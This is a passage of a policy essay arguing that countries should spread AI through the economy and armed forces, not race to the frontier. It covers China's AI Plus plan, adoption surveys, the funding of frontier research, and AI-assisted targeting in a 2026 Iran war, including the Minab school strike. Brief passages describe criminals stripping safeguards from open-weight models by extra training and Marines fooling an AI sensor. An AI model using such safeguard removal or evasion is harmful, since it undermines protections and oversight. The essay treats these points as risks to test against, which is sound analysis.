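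Neither deals with Japan's financial crash. The country's property and share bubble burst around 1990 and left its banks with bad loans for years, which would have held back growth whatever Japanese companies did with computers. So Japan shows that leading sectors aren't enough, but it is weaker evidence that adoption made the difference.

An older case supports Ding's argument. Before the First World War, Germany made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes, while American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that German income per person fell from 75% of the American level in 1870 to 69% in 1913.

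### What the theory leaves out

Drezner complains that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. This matters less for AI, which already has uses in most industries. His more serious complaint is that if the gains take decades to arrive, a politician who pays for them will have left office long before anyone sees them. Ding points to the training programmes in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as proof that governments can sometimes invest that far ahead. He adds that governments can at least avoid doing damage, for instance by not turning away the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

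Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find that Ding doesn't specify in advance which schools, courses or training schemes will spread a technology, which is the biggest gap in his theory for someone drafting a strategy. In hindsight, it is easy to conclude that a country where computers spread must have had good training. Ding concedes the point, saying that these institutions have changed form with each industrial revolution but kept the same function. His theory therefore implies that a government should train many more people to apply AI, but it doesn't show how to train them.

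### China's AI Plus plan

China has the most explicit national plan for adoption. Its cabinet, the State Council, set it out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It has three target dates:

- By 2027, more than 70% penetration of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents.
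- By 2030, more than 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth.
- By 2035, full entry into an "intelligent economy and smart society", with no number attached.

The 90% in the second target refers to smart devices and agents, although people often describe it as AI in 90% of the economy. Smart devices include phones, cars and home appliances. According to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. China could get much closer to 90% by selling people new phones, even if its factories became no more productive.

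More specific plans have followed. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) describes an October 2026 plan to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028. The manufacturing plan, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 model companies and for service providers that "understand AI and know industry". Such providers fit Ding's theory well, because a small factory may have nobody who can adapt a general model to its machines.

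China also has more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can try out AI before buying it, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One in Jinan plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by the state news agency, admits that many earlier projects never got past the demonstration stage.

### The American equivalents

The United States has no single plan of this kind. Its 2025 AI Action Plan contains many of the same measures but leaves most decisions to companies. The table compares what the two governments have ordered or proposed.

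| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | AI teaching at every level of education, with a detailed plan from April 2026 | AI skills in federally funded job training |
| Standards | National guidelines for datasets and for judging how mature a company's AI use is | Standards for AI agents, led by a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Procurement | Government purchases to support AI companies, and AI in public services | Language models for federal employees whose work would benefit |
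| Data, computing and energy | Shared datasets and a national computing network tied to electricity planning | Scientific datasets, and faster permits for data centres and power supply |
| Small firms | Pilot bases and support for specialised manufacturers | Advice from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the 2026 budget request proposed to stop funding |
| Exports | Open-weight models and help for poorer countries to build up their AI | Packages of chips, models and services, with government backing |

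The row on small firms shows the clearest American weakness. A machine shop with 30 employees can't hire its own AI team the way a bank can. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership is a network of centres meant to help such firms. Cutting it saves little money and removes one of the few American programmes that do what Ding recommends.

Energy is another weakness for the United States. China generates nearly a third of the world's electricity, more than twice as much as the United States, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. But China is short of chips, which AI users need as much as developers do. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a Tencent cloud executive, who said in 2025 that tighter American export controls would widen the adoption gap between the two countries, at least in the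 short term.

### Selling AI abroad

Washington has worked hard on the last row of the table. The Commerce Department has chosen its first 33 export packages, each put together by several companies, and planned to take applications for particular foreign deals from 30 November 2026, according to Cailian Press' *美国启动AI出口计划* (2026). The department is also setting up an export gateway, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes using the government's new term, "super intelligence". In late November, the department announced a deal that allows tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to go to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

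Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The Qatar deal shows how hard this is to judge, because a rich country with cheap energy needs little persuading to buy American chips. A better test would be whether the programme wins customers in countries that would otherwise have chosen Chinese systems.

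China's open-weight models are cheaper for customers and have now overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, according to Brookings. It suggests that the US government offer grants or subsidised computing for open American models.

Exports earn money and influence but do little for productivity at home. For example, a data centre in Doha doesn't make an American hospital run better. Exports belong in a diffusion strategy mainly because standards and habits spread along with products.

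### Which country uses AI more?

CSIS compares three surveys, by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes, by McKinsey and by Microsoft. They give three different answers.

| Survey | Date | What it counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | AI use among survey respondents | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
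| Microsoft | November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

The surveys disagree largely because they count different things. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, the ten largest employ half of all workers. All ten use AI, and so do nine of the other 90. A survey of firms would find 19% adoption, while a survey that counted workers whose employer uses AI would find about 55%. If one in five of those workers uses AI personally, a survey of workers' own use would find 11%.

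The SAS survey found 18 points more use in China but slightly more companies "fully implementing" AI in the United States, so China may lead in trying AI without leading in relying on it. McKinsey's figures seem to describe people more than companies, since the table's 56% for Greater China is exactly the sum of the 25% who used AI regularly for work and the 31% who used it for both work and private purposes. Microsoft estimates use partly from data that its own software sends back, which is probably less reliable in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps. Even if Microsoft's percentages are right, they imply 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, according to CSIS.

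The newest Chinese figures are also hard to compare with American ones. China's planning agency says that AI penetration in key industries has passed 80%, according to Xinhua. Xinhua doesn't define "penetration", but the figure could be so high because an industry counts once some of its firms use AI. The industry ministry puts adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%, according to Global Times. That figure is more useful, though it covers only manufacturers with annual sales above about $3 million. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about a tenth of firms said in autumn 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. The US survey is older and includes millions of very small businesses, so comparing its result with the 30% figure can't show which country is ahead.

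Each country leads on some other measures. China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States. American companies use cloud computing far more than Chinese companies do, which makes it easier to roll out software and keep it up to date. Differences like these were among the reasons Ding concluded in his book that America was better placed to spread AI. That conclusion still seems reasonable for office work, but not for factories.

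Some American adoption also depends on Chinese inventions. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, so an American company benefits from work that a Chinese one paid for. This supports Ding's point that a country can gain from a technology it didn't invent.

### What productivity data can show

Output per hour can't yet separate the effect of AI from everything else, though it should be a better measure than any survey because adoption is supposed to improve productivity. Suppose AI saves a fifth of workers 5% of their time, and they use all of that time to produce more. Productivity would rise by 1% in total, or 0.25% a year if the change took four years. American productivity growth often varies by a percentage point from one year to the next, so nobody could see the effect in the national figures.

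GDP has a different problem, because it counts the building of AI as well as its use. CSIS reports that without information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. That overstates how much growth depended on data centres, since America imports much of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. Even so, building many data centres could make an economy look more productive before their customers had gained anything.

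Weak productivity figures wouldn't prove that AI had failed. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and a productivity boom began less than ten years later. But believers in any technology can use that excuse indefinitely. Governments would learn more by comparing similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI, especially outside the technology industry. The United States could start now, since the Action Plan already calls for measuring how much AI helps with realistic tasks.

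### If AI does the research

Ding's theory is based on technologies that did not improve themselves. AI already helps build its successors, and if it could do most of that research alone, invention might become decisive again. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that China appears to lead in diffusion, but argues that it is reasonable to expect automated research to rapidly widen America's lead at the frontier. A country that had spent five years putting today's models into its factories might then face a rival whose models were much better at everything.

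Automated engineers would also weaken Ding's explanation of why adoption is slow. If an AI agent can study a factory, rewrite its software and train its staff, a country needs fewer people with those skills. Wei and Solingen ask whether this makes AI a special case, but Ding's reply doesn't address the question. Ding (2023) had already told the Senate intelligence committee that the argument was about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. The theory therefore can't rule out a decisive military advantage for whoever comes first.

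*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, partly answers this objection. It finds that runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Much depends on the "generation time", which is how long AI takes to complete one round of improving itself. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 24 months, and progress would become explosive. But if no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training and experiments need time, the explosion never happens. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so a less extreme version of the objection remains.

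A better model also can't do much to shorten delays in regulation and manufacturing. If a country leads at the frontier by only months, its rival can probably match its models before these delays are over, and Ding's pattern should hold. The pattern probably won't hold if the lead grows to the equivalent of ten years of progress. A government that bets on adoption therefore has to keep tracking how much AI is speeding up AI research.

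### What a diffusion strategy risks

A diffusion strategy does much better than racing on the five questions, but worse than it may seem at first.

| Question | Diffusion | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance frontier capability? | Not directly, though sales may pay for new models | Subsidies that reward buyers for always using the newest model |
| Does it shorten testing? | Not for developers, but users may rush | Adoption targets with fixed dates |
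| Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill? | Yes, unless someone prevents it | Separate approval for dangerous uses |
| Does it make the rival more fearful? | Only a little | Exports that leave other countries dependent, or a link to military plans |
| Can it be reversed? | Mostly, except for published models | Loss of the staff and skills that AI replaced |

Accidents are the main danger. China's planning agency wants to give priority to AI in mining, work at heights and disaster response. This is sensible if machines take over the most dangerous jobs, but a wrong answer in this work can kill someone. With wide adoption, many organisations may also depend on the same model and suffer from the same fault. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That accident did not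 involve AI. A faulty update to a model that thousands of hospitals used for diagnosis might be worse, because the computers would keep running and the mistakes would be harder to notice.

Adoption targets can add to the danger, because an official who has to reach 70% by 2027 has a reason to count a poorly tested system as a success. Zhu Keli advises China to go more slowly in education, healthcare and government than in industry. American agencies could follow the same advice by spreading AI quickly in billing and scheduling, while requiring trials, trained staff and a working manual backup where an error could kill someone.

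The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits open-weight models with making AI affordable across China's factories and logistics networks. But criminals can download these models too and remove their safeguards with some extra training, and the developer can't detect this or recall the model. A government that wants open models for adoption should therefore have them tested with the safeguards removed before release. OpenAI did a version of this in 2025, when it trained its open model GPT-OSS to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before deciding to release it. Most small firms don't need a frontier model, so a country could publish weaker ones and keep most of the economic benefit.

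## Does wider adoption speed up the frontier?

A government that promotes AI adoption to avoid a race to AGI may help fund one, because some of what hospitals and factories spend on AI goes to the companies building the next frontier model. How much this matters depends on where the money goes and how easily developers can turn it into research.

### From customers' bills to experiments

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

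Anthropic's accounts are the most useful, because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this spending was for research and development, and less than a third for serving customers. If research took two thirds, Anthropic spent about 37 cents of each dollar it received from customers on research compute, and about 18 cents on running models for them.

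Anthropic's compute spending is still rising, and reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares this with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Chinese developers also spend heavily on research. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) relays an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) put 58% of its spending into research compute in the first half of 2025. If both countries subsidise adoption, both may speed up their frontier developers.

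But customers don't cover all of AI companies' costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere, mainly investors. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered another 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

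A company with that much cash doesn't need a hospital's subscription to pay for its next experiment. Customers matter more as evidence to investors that the spending will pay off, but investors can also lose confidence. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 141% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, thinks this slowdown helps explain the collapse in the share prices of companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to rent out computing power.

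Adoption may also determine whether developers can pay for what they have already ordered. In *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages roughly $105 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. The company told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations.

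Commercial success can fund work that has little to do with customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who buys shares because banks like the company's coding tools is also financing an attempt at recursive self-improvement. Rising sales probably attract engineers and friendly politicians, though nobody has measured this well.

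### Shared chips, useful data and free models

Demand for running models also pays for chips that can train them. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Chipmakers can build factories on that scale only because they expect to sell to many more buyers than a few research laboratories.

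The industry might eventually build separate chips for training models and running them, which would weaken adoption's effect on the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt tasks repeatedly, so hardware that is good at running agents is also good for a growing part of training. A better reason to expect a weak effect is that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI.

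Use also generates data, and CSIS suggests that China's heavy consumer use could improve its models in narrow fields. There is good evidence that better data helps, but it concerns public datasets rather than data from customers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the public datasets and public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training about 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved because text collections grew larger and filtering got better. Records of what a factory asked its chatbot may be much less useful, although they could show a developer where its agents fail.

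The same experiment shows how much a follower can gain from published work alone. If the two improvements multiply, they make training about 44 times as efficient, at least for small models. A leader whose rivals catch up this way has a reason to release its next model sooner. But free open models also take away its customers. When Airbnb chooses Qwen, OpenAI and Anthropic lose revenue they could have spent on developing their next models. While investors remain generous, the pressure to release sooner probably matters more than the lost revenue.

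### Why cheap training runs are no comfort

Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there thinks the most powerful Claude models may have used more.

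Money from adoption probably matters, because good ideas seem to take expensive experiments to find. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, if they ran at 40% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. That is just over 2% of what Anthropic seems to have spent on research compute in six months. Even if it trained several such models, most of the money must have gone elsewhere, and much of it probably went on experiments, including those that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

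Better algorithms may also need a lot of compute before they produce large gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a large one. A developer with little compute might discard it.

Money may also explain more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR's estimate suggests. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI assistance accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not about 80%, because a company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive.

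### Where adoption slows research

Adoption can also hold the frontier back. Chips are scarce, and a chip that is serving a customer can't run an experiment. Epoch AI estimated in a June brief that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A subsidy that brings in customers this month could therefore slow research until new data centres open, a year or more later. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill also included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same capacity under a long contract. The extra revenue therefore bought less compute than it would have if demand had been lower.

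Customer demand for compute seems to slow research only a little, though. Anthropic gave most of its compute to research in the first half of 2026, when demand already exceeded supply. A developer that believes its future depends on the next model will probably limit customers' usage before it cuts research.

Buyers' preferences may do more. Many want a cheap model that rarely fails, so developers have to work on price and reliability to win their business. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have cut back because of usage costs. The consultancy also expects Anthropic to put the efficiency of its coding tool ahead of new capabilities in the near term, though this is a guess. Axios found that use was growing faster than costs were falling, so cheaper models may not reduce buyers' bills.

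Engineers can move too. Someone who spends the year fitting a model to an insurer's claims system isn't inventing a better training method.

### What $10 billion of adoption would do

Suppose a government programme adds $10 billion a year to what American organisations spend on adopting AI. A rough estimate of its effect on the frontier needs four assumptions:

1. Frontier developers receive 30% of the money, or $3 billion. The rest goes to consultants, training, equipment and ordinary software.
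2. They spend 37 cents of each dollar on research compute, as Anthropic seems to have done. That comes to $1.1 billion.
3. They already spend $60 billion a year on research compute. Anthropic's total compute bill is running at about $40 billion a year, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, and research is assumed to take two thirds of both.
4. Progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, which is the model Tadepalli uses, and the amount of labour doesn't change.

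Research compute then rises by 1.9%. Since 1.019 to the power 0.45 is about 1.008, progress speeds up by 0.8%, and a year's worth arrives three days early. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Added research compute | Progress speeds up by | A year's progress arrives early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.1 billion | 0.8% | 3 days |
| Developers receive 10% of the money | $0.4 billion | 0.3% | 1 day |
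| Developers receive 60% | $2.2 billion | 1.6% | 6 days |
| Progress rises in proportion to compute | $1.1 billion | 1.9% | 7 days |
| Investors add money, giving $1.30 of research compute per dollar of revenue | $3.9 billion | 2.9% | 10 days |
| The programme adds $100 billion | $11 billion | 7.9% | 27 days |
| It adds $100 billion, developers receive 60%, and investors add money | $78 billion | 45% | 114 days |

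The $1.30 assumes that half of the $2.60 OpenAI spent per dollar of revenue in 2025 went on research compute. The 30% is a guess, and the assumption a government could most easily replace with real data. Leaving Google, Meta and SpaceXAI out of the $60 billion makes the effect look larger than it is. The estimate also assumes that developers can get the chips.

Moving 1.5% of research labour into product work would cancel the three days. But companies with more revenue can hire more researchers, so this offset is unreliable.

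An ordinary adoption programme hardly speeds up frontier progress. A national campaign that also excited investors might make each year's progress arrive almost four months sooner. That is large compared with the American lead over China, which is only about six months, and it would leave much less time for testing.

### Which policies feed the frontier

The size of a programme matters less than who gets the money and whether investors can count on more of it.

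| Effect on the frontier | Policies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Subsidies for the newest models, long government contracts with frontier developers, export packages built around their models, and cheap power or faster permits for data centres without limits on their use | Developers get money or compute directly, and can raise more on the strength of it |
| Weak | Tax breaks for any AI purchase, AI courses for workers, and support for open models well behind the frontier | Some new customers choose frontier models, but much of the money goes elsewhere |
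| Hardly any | Advisers for small manufacturers, robots and sensors, digital records, hospital trials, and standards for safe use | The money pays for people and equipment that make existing models useful |

Long military contracts would belong in the top row. So do some of the policies Washington is pushing hardest, such as faster permits and AI exports. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the administration proposed to stop funding, belongs in the bottom row. These priorities are close to backwards if the aim is to compete without racing.

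A policy's design can move it down the table. A government could let firms spend a subsidy on any model that passes a test for the job, including an older or open one. Restricting the subsidy to last year's models would remove a reason to rush out new ones, but a firm that bought last year's Claude would still be paying Anthropic.

### How to notice that adoption is feeding a race

Policymakers need to know how much compute developers use for research, in absolute amounts as well as percentages. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of compute to serve customers and 70 for research, and customer use then doubles to 60. If research stays at 70, its share falls to 54%, and adoption hasn't increased the compute used for research. If research rises to 140, its share is still 70%, so the percentage alone wouldn't show that research compute had doubled.

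Developers have begun to publish some data on how they divide their compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting these figures regularly. Safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If revenue from adoption rose while that share fell, almost all the new money would be going into capabilities.

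Companies could make such figures look better by relabelling their work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers log every computing job and that independent auditors check the totals. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because excluding work that speeds up AI does more harm than including work that doesn't. Under such a rule, adapting a model to one insurer's forms could count as product development, while a general improvement in how it handles documents would count as capabilities work.

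Even good figures wouldn't show that a subsidy caused the growth, because investors might have paid for it anyway. Officials should therefore require companies that receive public adoption money to report how much of their new revenue comes from subsidised customers. If that share is large and research compute is rising with it, the government should move money from buying models to training people and adapting workplaces.

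Officials should also check their reasons for promoting adoption. If they start telling hospitals to buy the newest model because American developers need the revenue to stay ahead of China, the policy's purpose has shifted from spreading adoption to funding those developers.

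## Using existing AI in the armed forces

The military version of the argument for spreading AI through the economy is that armed forces gain more from fielding existing AI and reorganising around it than from owning the most advanced model.

### Why the inventor often loses the lead

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out the best-known version of this argument, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). To adopt a major innovation, a military needs money and what Horowitz calls organisational capital, the ability to change how its people train, get promoted and fight. Britain, for example, completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But its air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next twenty years, and the American and Japanese navies overtook the British navy.

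To use AI, armed forces seem to need the capacity to reorganise more than they need money. A commercial model is cheap compared with a warship, but using it well may mean taking decisions away from officers who spent their careers learning to make them.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends Ding's theory of economic diffusion to war. It argues that a general-purpose technology strengthens a military only after a long delay, through many separate improvements and higher industrial output. Militaries gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

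The test case is electricity in Britain and Russia around the First World War. The Russian military trained scientists, paid for research and built advanced electric mines, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured 100,000 men.

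Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap by itself. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, and find that Russia came much closer to matching Britain. This supports their argument, though Russian submarines also depended on German engines. They admit that one historical case can't prove a general theory.

The two theories differ on how long a lead lasts. Horowitz has argued that military AI will spread quickly if it stays close to commercial AI. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with few AI engineers to stay behind, because engineers have to adapt general models to each military job. Having the best model a few months early does not matter much in either theory.

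Ding and Dafoe also suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. That timetable now looks too slow for some uses. The Pentagon started Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, in 2017 and relied on it in a major war nine years later. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

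### What armed forces are adopting

| Use | What the AI does | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts drone video and satellite images, translates and summarises messages | Not for sorting images, but it helps with long or difficult texts |
| Targeting support | Combines sensor data, ranks targets and suggests which unit should strike | It may help, but accurate data matters more |
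| Logistics | Predicts which parts will fail and plans deliveries of fuel and ammunition | No |
| Drones | Keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link | No, because the model has to run on a small chip |
| Cyber defence | Finds and repairs flaws in software, and watches networks for intruders | Often, because attackers may have one |

Drones show how much modest AI can achieve. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

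The current American strategy is a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force. The memo launched seven "pace-setting projects", including work on drone swarms and on AI agents that help plan and fight battles. Hegseth also told officials to make new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models.

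The Pentagon has struggled to field equipment at that speed. Its Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Hegseth has removed some sources of delay, but in doing so he cut the staff of the office that independently tests weapons by about half in 2025, to 46 people.

China's armed forces call their goal "intelligentised" warfare. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and finds many young private companies among the winners. This suggests that the military can draw on China's civilian AI industry, as Ding and Dafoe's theory requires. But a contract doesn't show whether soldiers can use what they receive. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence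 experts worry about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing.

China also hasn't fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat experience to use in training or testing such systems. Xi Jinping has removed many senior commanders since 2023, and officers who fear a purge may be reluctant to experiment. China's strength in manufacturing should help it more with drones than with reorganising its command staffs.

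### The war with Iran

The main record of existing military AI in the field comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the current version of Project Maven.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven suggests which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with which weapon, and an officer can then order the strike on the same screen. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Anthropic's Claude, added in late 2024, lets them request lists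 of targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

According to the White House, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have hit without Maven. Planners had probably prepared much of the first day's target list before the war, and Iran was a far weaker opponent than China would be.

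The figures are also a poor measure of success. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Organising to destroy targets faster didn't help the United States work out which targets would end the war.

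### What happened at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, according to Egypt Independent.

The best-supported explanation is that American forces used an old record. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. Intelligence officers are expected to check old targeting data against newer images, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, but analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

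The American government has not formally accepted responsibility. Investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the campaign, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. In the summer, when asked about the strike, President Trump said he hadn't read the report and added, "I don't think it was us" (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. In March, officials told reporters that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In September, Bloomberg described an unpublished Pentagon review that differed in emphasis. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human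 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision.

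All these statements could be true. Maven may have worked as designed, recommended a target from an old record, and passed it to an officer who approved it. In that case, the problem was that nobody checked whether the building was still military. Asking whether a human or a machine was to blame would miss this.

Such mistakes also happen without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the target using an outdated map, and the databases meant to catch the mistake still had the embassy's old address. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what militaries already do.

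AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. Software that compared each target record with recent images might have flagged the fence and the new entrance, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features. Human analysts could also make these comparisons. If each one takes half an hour, 63 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. But the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter piece that summarises Bloomberg's findings.

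### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, a habit called automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

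Training can reduce over-reliance on AI or make it worse. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with more experience were more careful. This is worrying because an army that gives thousands of soldiers a new tool and only a short course may leave them relying on it too much.

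Time pressure makes checking harder. Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI, quoted in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026), says the faster pace pushed commanders to create targets more quickly. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become a formality.

Military AI can also be brittle, working well in conditions like those of its training and badly in others. In 2021 an American general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target-recognition program that looked excellent until testers showed it missiles from a different angle. It was then right about 25% of the time, though its output showed 90% confidence. Enemies will look for such weaknesses. In another test, US Marines got past an AI sensor by somersaulting towards it and hiding under a cardboard box.

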